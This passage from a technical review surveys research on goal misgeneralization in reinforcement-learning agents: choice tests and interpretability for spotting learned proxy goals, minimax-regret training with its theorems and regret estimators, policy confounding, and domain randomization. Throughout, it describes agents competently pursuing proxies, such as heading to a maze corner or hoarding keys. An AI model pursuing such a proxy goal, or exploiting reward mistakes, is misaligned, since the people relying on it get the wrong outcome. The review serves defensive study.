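where φ_g describes the training object and v_g is its value before the stage. The formula accounts for both of the effects in two-stage training. It changes w in only one direction, so much of what an earlier stage added remains. And if the new object already has a high value because it is red, 1/τ − v_g is small and the agent learns little about its shape.

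Brown and Young publish their fitted numbers, so it is possible to work through a case. With τ = 0.698, training on red crosses should raise their value to 1/0.698 = 1.43. The values of similar objects change too:

| Object | Value before training | Value after training on red crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | −1.38 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | −1.19 | 0.57 |
| Red diamond | −1.76 | −0.94 |

In a maze with a blue cross and a red diamond, the formula in step 3 then predicts that the agent reaches the cross first 56% of the time, the diamond first 12% of the time and neither 32% of the time. This matches the red-cross agent's observed preference for crosses.

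Across all the agents, the method predicted the more frequent choice in 88% of pairs that were not near-ties, or 79% when Brown and Young counted only episodes in which the agent reached an object. They measured overall error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed probabilities match. The error was 0.151 for this method and 0.368 for a guess that gave all three outcomes equal probability. The best possible fit with a separate score for every object and agent would still have had an error of 0.092. The method's error rose only to 0.153 on training histories that Brown and Young had not used for fitting. When they fitted the method only to single-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage agents, its error was 0.185, about half that of the equal-probability guess.

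A version that ignored the first training stage did much worse, with an error of 0.204. A version that used both stages but ignored their order had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full method's. Order clearly matters for some agents, but it explains little of the overall variation, and Brown and Young say their method may not fully capture its effect.

Their experiments used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, so it cannot represent an agent that likes red crosses but neither red nor crosses in general. The data requirement may be a bigger obstacle for a designer. Fitting the 57 numbers required choice tests on many similar agents, using the same test pairs on which the method's predictions were then evaluated. The designer would also have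 to list the features and build the tests.

Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed. Their method makes a single prediction for each training history, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents with identical training could prefer opposite objects. Such a prediction can help researchers choose tests for a particular agent, but it can't replace those tests.

### Whether agents prefer colour or shape

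The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues went for a yellow gem, which matched the training object's colour, over a line that matched its shape. Agents in Brown and Young's mazes usually chose by shape. Part of the difference may be that the first agents sometimes went to the gem because they couldn't see the line. The program shrank the maze image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this erased the line completely in about half of levels and the gem in only a fifth.

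Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed this in their simplified maze, and most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The colour channels seem to explain much of this, because an agent that finds the yellow line through the green channel can also see the yellow gem but can't see a red line on a black background. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents, which was less than the researchers had expected. They also trained 100 agents on a red line and expected no such ambiguity, because a red line uses only one channel. Those agents split about evenly between preferring a yellow line and preferring a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

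In Brown and Young's mazes, red, blue and green each used a separate channel, so no object's colour was a mixture of two others. Each object also took up 16 by 16 pixels in the agent's image, enough to show its shape. These differences could explain why agents favoured shape more there, although the red-diamond agent shows that an agent could still favour colour. None of these experiments varied the differences one at a time, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

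There is only weak evidence that convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network Brown and Young's agents used, generally prefer shape, although Brown and Young cite this as a known preference. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained agents with such networks to bump into whichever of two objects matched a one-word instruction. One word always went with, for example, a black pencil, and no other training object was black or a pencil. They then tested the agents by giving this word with a blue pencil and a black fork. Agents that had also learned eight shape words and eight colour words tended to choose by colour. Only agents that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words clearly preferred shape.

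Hill and colleagues conclude that the preference comes mainly from the training data. They contrast this with *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which found a preference for shape in networks trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with many more categories based on shape than on colour. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) also found that simple networks acquire a preference for shape from few examples, but its labels followed shape too. In Brown and Young's mazes, colour and shape identified the training object equally well, so neither result really predicts what their agents would do. A designer should not assume which feature an agent will learn in a new environment. It also helps to describe the candidate proxies as the agent receives them, in colour channels and shrunken images, because the network may not represent "yellow" as a single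 feature.

### Reading the rule from inside the network

When nobody can build a situation that separates the candidate proxies, the designer can still inspect the network while it processes training inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether such inspection reveals how a model will behave on new inputs. Their models were small Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained as classifiers, not as reinforcement learning agents.

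Li and colleagues trained 270 models to label strings of brackets as true or false, varying the models' size, training settings and random seeds. In training, a counting rule (equal numbers of opening and closing brackets) and a nesting rule (every bracket properly closed) always gave the same label. The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an order that broke the nesting rule. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training. On the test strings, some followed the counting rule and others came close to following the nesting rule.

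A Transformer's attention heads control how much each position in the input influences another. Li and colleagues used only training-type strings to look for heads that separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest, because the nesting rule depends on this difference. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the test strings. Of the models that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head, so the absence of one was weaker evidence that a model did not follow the rule.

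They also tested how well the heads could rank models not used for fitting, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The heads scored 0.85, while the models' size and training settings alone scored 0.95. For combinations of settings missing from the fitting data, the heads scored 0.73 and the settings alone scored 0.54, so looking inside the models helped most with unfamiliar kinds of model.

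Li and colleagues then flattened the attention, so that each head attended equally to all the earlier positions. If the heads had carried out the nesting rule, this should have made the models follow it less closely. That happened in models whose heads consistently attended to the violating positions on the test strings. In models with another type of head, which attended to the non-violating positions on those strings, flattening the attention made the model follow the rule more closely, even though having these heads was a good sign that a model followed the rule.

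A designer who wants only to predict behaviour can use such a sign without knowing its cause. Correcting the model by removing or strengthening a component requires more evidence, because the change could have the opposite of the intended effect. Training inputs may not provide that evidence. A quarter of the heads that behaved like the second type on training strings switched to attending to violations on test strings. Flattening the attention reduced accuracy on training-type strings by only 0.6 percentage points but substantially changed behaviour on test strings, so a component that seems unimportant in training may matter much more elsewhere.

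The experiment also showed that the listing step can miss a rule. Eighteen one-layer models followed a third rule on the test strings, judging each by its first bracket. This rule would have been right on only about three quarters of the training strings, so nobody would have listed it as a candidate, and the models did not use it on those strings. Li and colleagues think it was left over from early training, since many one-layer models seemed to use it for a while. A designer who has saved earlier versions of an agent should check which cues they relied on and add those to the list.

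In a second test, 79 small language models turned English statements into questions, and heads that focused on the main clause's auxiliary verb again predicted which rule a model would apply. Flattening those heads changed almost nothing. In both tests, Li and colleagues knew the candidate rules in advance and could check their interpretation of the heads against many models whose behaviour on new inputs they had measured. A designer with a single agent has no such set of models to check against.

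Without a case that distinguishes the possible proxies, an agent's internals can be as ambiguous as its behaviour. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training data mention male doctors, but no female doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word could represent "doctor" or "male", and no training sentence can show which. Finding out requires a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor or a doctor who isn't a man, the same kind of distinguishing case that the choice tests need.

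Mini and colleagues could create such cases for their maze agent by moving the cheese. They found 11 of 128 channels in one layer whose activity tracked the cheese's position. When they replaced that activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore influenced the agent largely through the information they carried about the cheese's position. But moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more strongly than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also have been tracking it.

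## Making rare revealing levels count: training against regret

Choice tests find a proxy only if someone thought to list it. Minimax-regret training needs no such list because it automatically searches for levels where the agent earns much less than it could. If the agent follows a proxy, many of these will be distinguishing levels, and training on them with a correct reward encourages the agent to pursue the intended goal instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an ideal version of this method works and tested existing search methods in three maze games.

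### Regret and the two training objectives

If V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, the policy's regret there is

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. For a distribution of levels Λ, V(π; Λ) and G(π; Λ) are averages over the levels that Λ produces.

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for maximum expected value. It looks for the policy that achieves

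max_π V(π; Λ_train),

where Λ_train is the training distribution. Minimax expected regret replaces this objective with

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ).

The inner maximum selects the distribution of levels where the policy's average regret is highest, and training aims to minimize that regret. Whatever selects the levels is called the adversary. Average regret can't exceed the regret on the worst level, so the worst distribution can put all its probability on that level. The objective therefore amounts to keeping regret low in every level the adversary can choose, however rare that level is in the training distribution.

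An adversary that looked only for low returns would choose levels that no policy can solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary in a maze game where a mouse has to reach some cheese. In most of their runs, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels the adversary stored, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. An adversary that looks for high regret avoids this problem, because regret is zero in an unsolvable level, where no policy could have done better.

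### What the two theorems guarantee

In both theorems, a share α of levels in the training distribution and a larger share β in the test distribution are distinguishing by a margin C. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Training may stop at any policy that comes within a tolerance ε of the best value of the training objective.

The first theorem is the earlier result that, under ordinary training with returns between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy can be within the tolerance if α ≤ ε. The theorem also shows that such a policy can lose more than βC on average in the test distribution, because in each distinguishing level it can follow a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than C.

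The second theorem is about minimax expected regret. Every policy within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best possible return in the test distribution. The proof takes three steps:

1. The adversary can choose any distribution over the available levels, including the test distribution. The policy's regret in the test distribution is therefore no larger than its worst-case regret.
2. The theorem assumes that the policy observes which level it is in, so a single policy could act optimally in every level. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a worst-case regret of at most ε.
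3. The policy's regret in the test distribution is therefore at most ε.

This proof does not involve the proxy, so nobody needs to know what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return under every possible distribution of levels must be within ε of the minimax-regret optimum.

As an example, suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, and a policy that pursues the proxy loses more than 0.9 in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere. Its average regret depends on how often it meets those levels:

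| Share of distinguishing levels | Average regret of the proxy policy | Within the tolerance of 0.02? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (training distribution) | Between 0.009 and 0.01 | Yes |
| 2.3% | Between 0.0207 and 0.023 | No |
| 100% (chosen by an ideal adversary) | Between 0.9 and 1 | No |

Ordinary training may accept the proxy policy because it is only 0.01 short of perfect. Faced with the same policy, an ideal adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, where the policy's regret is at least 45 times the tolerance. In this example, raising the share of distinguishing levels from 1% to just 2.3% would be enough to rule out the policy.

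The comparison somewhat favors minimax regret because it uses the same tolerance in both cases, even though getting every level within 0.02 of its best return is much harder than getting the average within 0.02. The theorems do not show that the same amount of training would achieve both.

The adversary also doesn't have to find the worst distribution. If it always finds one whose regret is within η of the worst, the bound grows from ε to ε + η. With η = 0.1, the guarantee in the example weakens from 0.02 to 0.12, which still rules out a proxy policy with a regret of 0.9. But if the adversary never finds the distinguishing levels, η can be 0.9 or more, and the guarantee no longer rules out the proxy policy.

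Training may not reach such a policy. *SPADE* (2026) reports that work from 2025 proved that one version of this training converges to a first-order Nash equilibrium, a point where neither the agent nor the adversary can gain from a small change. For a neural network, such a point could still be far from the optimum that the second theorem assumes.

### How the methods choose training levels

Domain randomization is the standard method and has no adversary. At every training step, it samples a new batch of levels from the training distribution and trains the agent on them. If 1% of the generator's levels are distinguishing, about 1% of the agent's experience will come from such levels.

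Robust prioritized level replay, or PLR, keeps a buffer, which is a store of levels with high estimated regret. In these experiments the buffer held 4,096 levels. The method switches at random between two operations:

1. Generate a batch of new levels from the training distribution and run the agent in them without training it. Estimate its regret in each level, and keep those with higher estimates than levels already in the buffer.
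2. Draw a batch of levels from the buffer, favouring those with the highest regret. Train the agent on them and update their estimates.

ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds a third operation. After each training step, it makes altered copies of the levels it has just used, estimates the agent's regret in the copies and stores those with high estimates. Each copy gets 12 small random edits, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL could make more distinguishing levels only from those the generator had already produced.

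PLR and ACCEL both need an estimate of regret, which depends on the usually unknown best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimators:

- **Best return seen so far.** Take the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level and subtract its current average return there.
- **Exact solution.** Calculate the best possible return with a separate program and subtract the agent's current average return.

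In mazes with cheese, the separate program finds the length d of the shortest path to the cheese. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.999, so the best return is 0.999^(d − 1), or about 0.98 when the cheese is 20 steps away. In a more complicated game with three keys and ten chests, or ten keys and three chests, the program checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting them. A designer who can solve every level this way has little need for a trained agent, so results with exact regret mainly show how much a better estimator could achieve.

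### The share of distinguishing levels each method needed

All three games used mazes on a 13-by-13 grid, with walls placed at random on about a quarter of the squares.

- In **Cheese in the Corner**, the cheese was in the top left corner in ordinary levels and could be anywhere in distinguishing ones. The proxy was to go to the corner.
- In **Cheese on a Dish**, the cheese and a dish shared a square in ordinary levels and had separate places in distinguishing ones. Reaching either of them ended the episode, and the proxy was to go to the dish.
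- In **Keys and Chests**, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The reward and the proxy were the same as in the key-and-chest game of Langosco and colleagues, and each key opened one chest.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on mixes containing 0.001% to 10% distinguishing levels, and also 0% and 100% for comparison. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and the test used 256 distinguishing levels. They also checked whether agents that failed the test had lost their skills. These agents still did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they competently went to the corner, went to the dish or hoarded keys.

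| Method | Regret estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | None | Needed about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish |
| PLR | Best return seen | Worked at 1% in Cheese in the Corner, but was generally the least robust of the regret methods |
| PLR | Exact | Worked at 1% in Cheese in the Corner |
| ACCEL | Best return seen | Worked at 1% in Cheese in the Corner, but did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests |
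| ACCEL | Exact | Worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001% |

Except in Keys and Chests, where estimating regret caused trouble, the regret methods trained on distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them. They also remained robust at some shares of distinguishing levels where domain randomization failed. But PLR, and ACCEL with the best return seen, each failed too when the share was low enough.

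At the published settings, domain randomization trains on about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps in either of the cheese games. If 0.001% of levels are distinguishing, that includes only about 16 of them, each used once. ACCEL generates about as many new levels in the same amount of training, so it also produces about 16. With exact regret, it can identify them, keep them in the buffer and fill the buffer with variants of them, which was apparently enough to change what the agent learned.

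Training longer with domain randomization is not a good substitute for the regret methods. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization gradually stopped producing agents that went for the dish as training continued past 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not make agents as robust as most of the regret methods did in 200 million. In the cheese games, the regret methods took about 80 minutes per run on one GPU, compared with 40 for domain randomization, because they also ran the agent in levels they didn't train on.

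Neither these percentages nor the 2% that was enough in CoinRun carries over to other environments. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's observation marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, to make the dish easier to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked each once, all the methods were fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Marking the dish more often made domain randomization much more likely to fail but made little difference to the regret methods. The number of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needs therefore depends partly on how strongly the network favours the proxy.

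A good average can also hide failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested individual agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Stronger methods produced agents that succeeded in more positions, but some agents still had blind spots, positions where they failed to get the cheese. An ideal minimax-regret agent would have none.

### When the estimate hides the failure

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL succeeded when it used exact regret but did worse than domain randomization when it estimated regret from the best return seen so far. Both versions used the same adversary and edits, so the estimator must have caused the difference.

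For example, suppose every level has either only three keys or only three chests, so the agent can open at most three chests. In an ordinary level, it opens 2.5 chests on average and has sometimes opened all three. Ignoring discounting, its estimated regret is 0.5, which is correct. In a distinguishing level, it spends so long collecting keys that it only ever opens one chest, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. The adversary then fills the buffer with ordinary levels and discards the distinguishing levels that would correct the agent.

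Abdel Sadek and colleagues give essentially this explanation. With only three chests in the maze, the agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance, so the highest return seen is a poor estimate of the highest possible. The wrong estimates harmed ACCEL more than PLR, apparently because ACCEL can copy levels, which multiplied the effects of the errors.

This is a weakness in a method for correcting proxies, because the more reliably an agent pursues the proxy, the less often it happens to find the return it is missing, and the smaller its estimated regret becomes. Random exploration helps, especially early in training, but it helps least when success takes several steps in the right order.

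Research on estimating regret has continued in 2026, mostly to help agents learn harder tasks rather than to correct their goals. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) criticises two common estimators. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the best return seen and subtracts the critic's predicted return instead of the measured return. Positive value loss adds up the amounts by which results beat the critic's predictions. Agents usually do worse than predicted on hard levels, so both estimators tend to miss those levels.

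Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, looks for levels that went worse than the critic's predictions suggested. From each moment t in an episode, it looks up to n steps ahead and calculates

V_max = the largest value, for k from 0 to n, of (discounted rewards over the next k steps + γ^k × the critic's prediction at step t + k),

where γ is the discount factor. It then subtracts the value that the agent actually had after all n steps, using the same kind of sum. The score combines these differences for different values of n and averages them over the episode. An agent that reached a promising position and then wasted it gets a high score. But the critic may also be too optimistic about a level that nobody can solve, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero if the agent has never solved the level.

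They tested this in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocked the only route to the goal. Few random mazes required a key, but all the test mazes did. PLR did extremely poorly with either of the older estimators and much better with the new one. A more elaborate method trained a second network to build each maze as the agent explored it. This method did even better, and its advantage grew in larger mazes, but it took about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL.

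The formulas suggest what each estimator would output for an agent that pursues a proxy. Suppose the mouse always goes to the corner, the cheese is somewhere else, and the best possible return is 1, ignoring discounting. Suppose also that the critic keeps predicting a return of 1 until the episode ends without a reward. The assumption about the critic is plausible because Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun critic responded to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there.

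| Estimate | The agent has never reached this cheese | The agent reached it once, some time ago |
|---|---|---|
| Exact regret | 1 | 1 |
| Best return seen minus current average | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | −1 | 0 |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 0 |
| Maximised negative advantage | 0 | Above 0 |

The two older estimators would miss this level even after a success, because they rely on a critic that has also learned the proxy. The new estimator would detect the poor episode, but its rule for unsolved levels cancels the score until the agent has reached the cheese at least once. These are calculations, not experimental results, and Mead and colleagues did not test whether their method corrects a learned proxy.

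The same blind spot appears in language model training. *Frontier Learning* (2026) gives a model several attempts at each reasoning problem and defines regret as 1 minus the success rate if any attempt succeeds, and as 0 otherwise. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an 85% chance of failing 16 attempts in a row, in which case the problem scores zero. This scoring is sensible for finding problems the model can learn from now, but it would miss a rare case in which the model consistently pursues the wrong goal.

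Another option is to train a second agent to show what is possible in each level, as PAIRED did in 2020. This doesn't help if the second agent also fails. The FARR method trains a separate solver for every level it scores, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation when each solver needs a lot of experience.

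Regret estimates can also be too high. If a coin flip that no policy can influence decides whether a level's return is 0 or 1, the best possible expected return is 0.5. The agent will eventually get a return of 1, and a regret estimate based on the best return seen will then stay at about 0.5. The true regret is zero, so training on the level is a waste of time. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) lists this kind of randomness among the causes of misestimated regret, which it calls a fundamental challenge for the field.

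*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) scores a level by how much a trial training step on it changes the network's weights, instead of estimating regret. In tests on unfamiliar mazes, its average score over the middle half of results was 0.964, compared with 0.808 for the best competing method. The method might also flag levels where a proxy fails, since an unexpected outcome can change the weights a lot, but the paper does not test this. The second theorem would not cover such training either, because the size of the change is not a measure of regret.

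A good choice of levels won't help if the network has become worse at learning. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied PLR in a large collection of simulated physics tasks. In the most complex ones, PLR kept giving high priority to levels that the agent rarely solved, while the network's weights grew and its critic got worse at ranking outcomes. Limiting the size of the weights and changing how the critic represented its predictions improved results for PLR, ACCEL and a third method, without changing how any of them chose levels. If regret training fails to correct an agent, the designer should check whether the buffer contains distinguishing levels and whether the agent is still improving on the levels it gets.

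### Why training could succeed with no distinguishing levels

When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, PLR had none to store, and ACCEL's usual edits could not make any. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a version of ACCEL whose last edit moved the cheese to a random place or, in Keys and Chests, randomly made either the keys or the chests scarce. This version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and could prevent goal misgeneralization, even though the original training distribution contained no such levels.

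This is consistent with the argument that training levels cannot decide between goals that agree on them. Once an edit moves the cheese, rewarding the agent for reaching the cheese is no longer the same as rewarding it for reaching the corner, so training can favour one goal over the other. The new information came from whoever wrote an edit that moves the cheese and a reward function that rewards reaching it anywhere. In two other versions, the edits made distinguishing levels no more often than the generator did, so they could not make any if the generator made none.

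The designer had to let the position of the cheese vary, but did not need to know that the agent had learned to go to the corner. If the generator and the edits can only produce yellow lines, no adversary can produce a level that shows whether an agent is following colour or shape.

### When the guarantee fails

The second theorem covers only test distributions made up of levels the adversary could have chosen. In one experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the displaced cheese to a region around the corner during training, then tested the agents with cheese anywhere. Domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the region, while the regret methods succeeded in some cases. An agent can therefore generalize beyond its training levels, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

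The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters. If some mazes have two identical doors with the cheese behind one of them, and the agent gets only one try, its worst-case regret is at least 0.5 whatever it does. A policy can then be optimal under the minimax objective even if following a proxy gives it a regret of 0.4 in other, fully visible mazes. For a test distribution made up of those other mazes, the bound on regret rises from ε to ε + 0.5.

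Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) explain in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once the agent's regret is no higher than this limit in any level, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall any further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the objective, following this work, so that training continues to reduce regret in the remaining levels.

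A small regret isn't necessarily harmless, because it can mean a small loss every time or a small chance of losing everything. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that comparing performance with the optimum does not separate beneficial outcomes from harmful ones. They propose comparing it with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. For example, if the best possible return is 1, an agent with a regret of 0.02 has a return of 0.98. This is worse than not deploying the agent if the return without it is 0.99, but much better if that return is 0.3.

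The assumption that the reward is correct in unusual levels may be the hardest to meet. Suppose a programming mistake gives a reward of 1 for touching a certain wall in 0.01% of levels. In ordinary training, touching the wall adds at most 0.0001 to the average return, so the agent may never learn to do it. But an agent that ignores the wall has high regret in those levels under the faulty reward function. An adversary that could compute regret exactly would find them and train the agent to touch the wall. Regret training therefore increases the influence of rare reward mistakes as well as rare distinguishing levels.

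A designer can reduce this risk by regularly checking what the reward function rewards in the levels with the highest estimated regret. This can also reveal a proxy that nobody had listed. For example, if most of the levels in the buffer have the cheese far from the corner, the agent has probably learned to go to the corner.

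## Varying irrelevant features and using causal structure

Regret training needs a generator that can produce revealing levels. A designer without one may still know something useful about the task, for example that a cube's colour should not affect how a robot lifts it, or that darkness does not cause light traffic. Several corrections use such knowledge to alter the training data or the agent. Others deal with correlations that come from the agent's own behaviour rather than the levels.

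### How an agent's habits create a proxy

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this second problem policy confounding. Its main example is the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour.

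A trained agent goes up on green and down on purple, then follows a separate path to each goal. Its location now reveals which signal it received, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward. If the two signals are equally likely, the upper path means different things depending on how the agent got there:

| How the agent reached the upper path | Chance that the signal was green | Average reward for entering the green goal |
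|---|---|---|
| By moving at random | 50% | 0 |
| By following its trained policy | 100% | 1 |
| By slipping from the lower path | 0% | −1 |

The formal definition compares observing a situation with creating it. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent keeps track of, here its location. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same mismatch occurs for the next state instead of the reward R. The left side covers only the states that the policy visits. On the right, "do" means that someone places the agent at that location, so all the states that look the same to the agent count, including those where the signal was purple.

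Suau and colleagues tested this by adding ice that pushed agents from one path to the other. The average return in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as the agents settled into their routes. They also switched the remembered signal in an agent's input and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a strong effect near the end of the maze, where the agent chooses a goal. By 100,000 steps, it had an effect only at the start. The agent had learned to use the signal when choosing a goal and then stopped, so an earlier saved version might have been better than the final one.

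In CoinRun, the coin was next to the wall whatever the agent did. The T-Maze contains every combination of signal and location, but the trained agent stops visiting half of them, so a designer who checked only the level generator would miss the problem.

### Changing which experiences the agent trains on

Suau and colleagues compared PPO, which trains only on episodes from the current policy, with DQN, which stores past experience and trains on samples from it. PPO agents failed in altered versions of all three mazes. DQN agents still performed optimally there long after they had settled on a route, because their stored experience included other routes. In the T-Maze, this worked with 100,000 stored steps but not with 10,000, because the smaller store soon contained little except the agent's latest route.

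Adding random actions also helped in two of the mazes. DQN agents with the small store kept their skill in the icy maze when 10% of their actions remained random, and so did PPO agents when the environment replaced 20% of their actions with random ones. Neither change was enough in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent must fetch a key before going to a door. Agents learn that they always have the key when they are near the door, and they fail when an episode starts there.

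A plausible reason is that random actions almost never take an agent to the door without the key. Suppose a seven-cell corridor has the key at one end and the door at the other, and the agent starts two cells from the key. If 20% of its actions are random, about 10% go the wrong way. An agent heading for the key would then reach the door without it about once in 6,600 episodes. Starting some episodes near the door would produce this situation directly. Adding much more noise could also produce it, but could change which route is best or make a real robot unsafe.

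A change to the training calculation can also weaken the habit. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, studies the advantage function, which subtracts the average return for situations that look the same to the agent. The result is

A = (1 − p)(Q − Q_other),

where Q is the return after one state and action, p is how often that combination occurs among those that look the same, and Q_other is the average return of the rest. Suppose an agent near the door has the key in 99 of 100 visits, always moves towards the door, and gets 1 with the key and 0 without it. Training on raw returns gives 99 pushes of strength 1 towards the door and nothing in the other direction. With advantages, the 99 successes each have a strength of 0.01 and the failure has a strength of −0.99, so the two sides balance.

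In three simple environments, agents coped with unfamiliar routes when trained on advantages but not when trained on raw returns. The effect comes from training on small batches, since the subtraction makes no difference to the exact average over all the data. Training on advantages also can't replace missing experience. If the agent always has the key near the door, every advantage there is zero, and the agent learns nothing about what to do without the key. PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the earlier tests. Suau finds that batch size and the common practice of rescaling advantages can also affect what the network learns.

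### Randomizing a feature that matters

A designer who believes that a feature is irrelevant can vary it at random in training, so that it no longer predicts the right action. Robotics researchers do this with domain randomization, varying textures, friction and sensor noise in simulators. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) extends the idea to language-model agents that use software tools, training them with noisy text, temporary errors and distracting extra tools.

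The method can destroy an agent's skill if the designer is wrong about the feature. Suppose a delivery robot must cross a road with a traffic light that is green half the time. Crossing on green earns 1, crossing on red costs 4 and waiting earns 0. The designer worries that the robot will rely on colour, so a program recolours the light at random in a share r of its camera images. The real light and the reward stay the same. The image then shows the wrong colour with probability r/2, so crossing when it shows green is worth

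(1 − r/2) − 4(r/2) = 1 − 2.5r.

| Share of images recoloured | Image shows the true colour | Value of crossing when it shows green | Best policy in training | Average return with normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | Cross on green | 0.5 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.5 | Cross on green | 0.5 |
| 60% | 70% | −0.5 | Always wait | 0 |
| 100% | 50% | −1.5 | Always wait | 0 |

Up to 40%, the robot can still learn to use the light. Above that, a robot that learns the best policy never crosses, and more training of the same kind will not help. The designer could notice this by testing the robot with normal images. But if pedestrians always cross on green in training, the robot could follow them instead and keep its full return. It would then have learned a proxy because of the randomization, and the designer would not notice by testing it with normal images.

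Changing the real light along with the image would not cause this problem, because the reward would change too. Similarly, an agent in CoinRun learns to look for the coin when the real coin is moved, but learns to ignore the coin's picture when only the picture is moved. Before randomizing anything, a designer should check whether the correct action and the reward will still match what the agent sees.

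Even realistic variation can cause problems. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that very broad variation can make a robot slow and imprecise even in normal conditions, and that implausible combinations can "teach the wrong invariances". *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) also describes overcautious policies when the dynamics or rewards vary widely. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case where every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet the policy with the highest reward across them violates a safety limit in the real environment. Changing how often training uses each simulator does not prevent the violation.

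### Swapping parts of the state and predicting the result

Designers often can't randomize the internal variables of a real system. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that alters recorded experience instead. In its example, a car drives in heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic don't affect each other, but both depend on the time of day and people's activities, which the car does not observe. A hidden common cause like this is called a confounder.

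In a state-confounded decision process, each part of the next state depends on the current state, the action and a hidden cause. The goal in the robust version is to find the policy with the best worst-case return when the hidden cause's distribution can shift by up to a set amount. Ordinary robust training prepares the policy for changes in how the environment responds to actions, but doesn't model a hidden cause separately.

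Ding and colleagues prove that this difference can be large. In their example, the agent chooses between two actions on the first step, and a hidden cause determines which one leads to a state that earns 1 on every later step. Ordinary robust training produces a policy that always picks the action that normally works. If the hidden cause can reverse completely, that policy guarantees a return of only 1 over 101 steps, while choosing at random guarantees an expected return of 51. As with the yellow gem and the red line, random choice only limits the worst expected loss.

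Their practical algorithm, RSC-SAC, changes the data for a standard algorithm called SAC:

1. Select a share of the recorded steps in a training batch.
2. In each one, replace one randomly chosen number in the state with its value from another step. Choose the other step to maximize (difference in that number)² / (sum of squared differences in the other numbers).
3. Use a learned model to predict the next state and the reward for the altered state and the original action.
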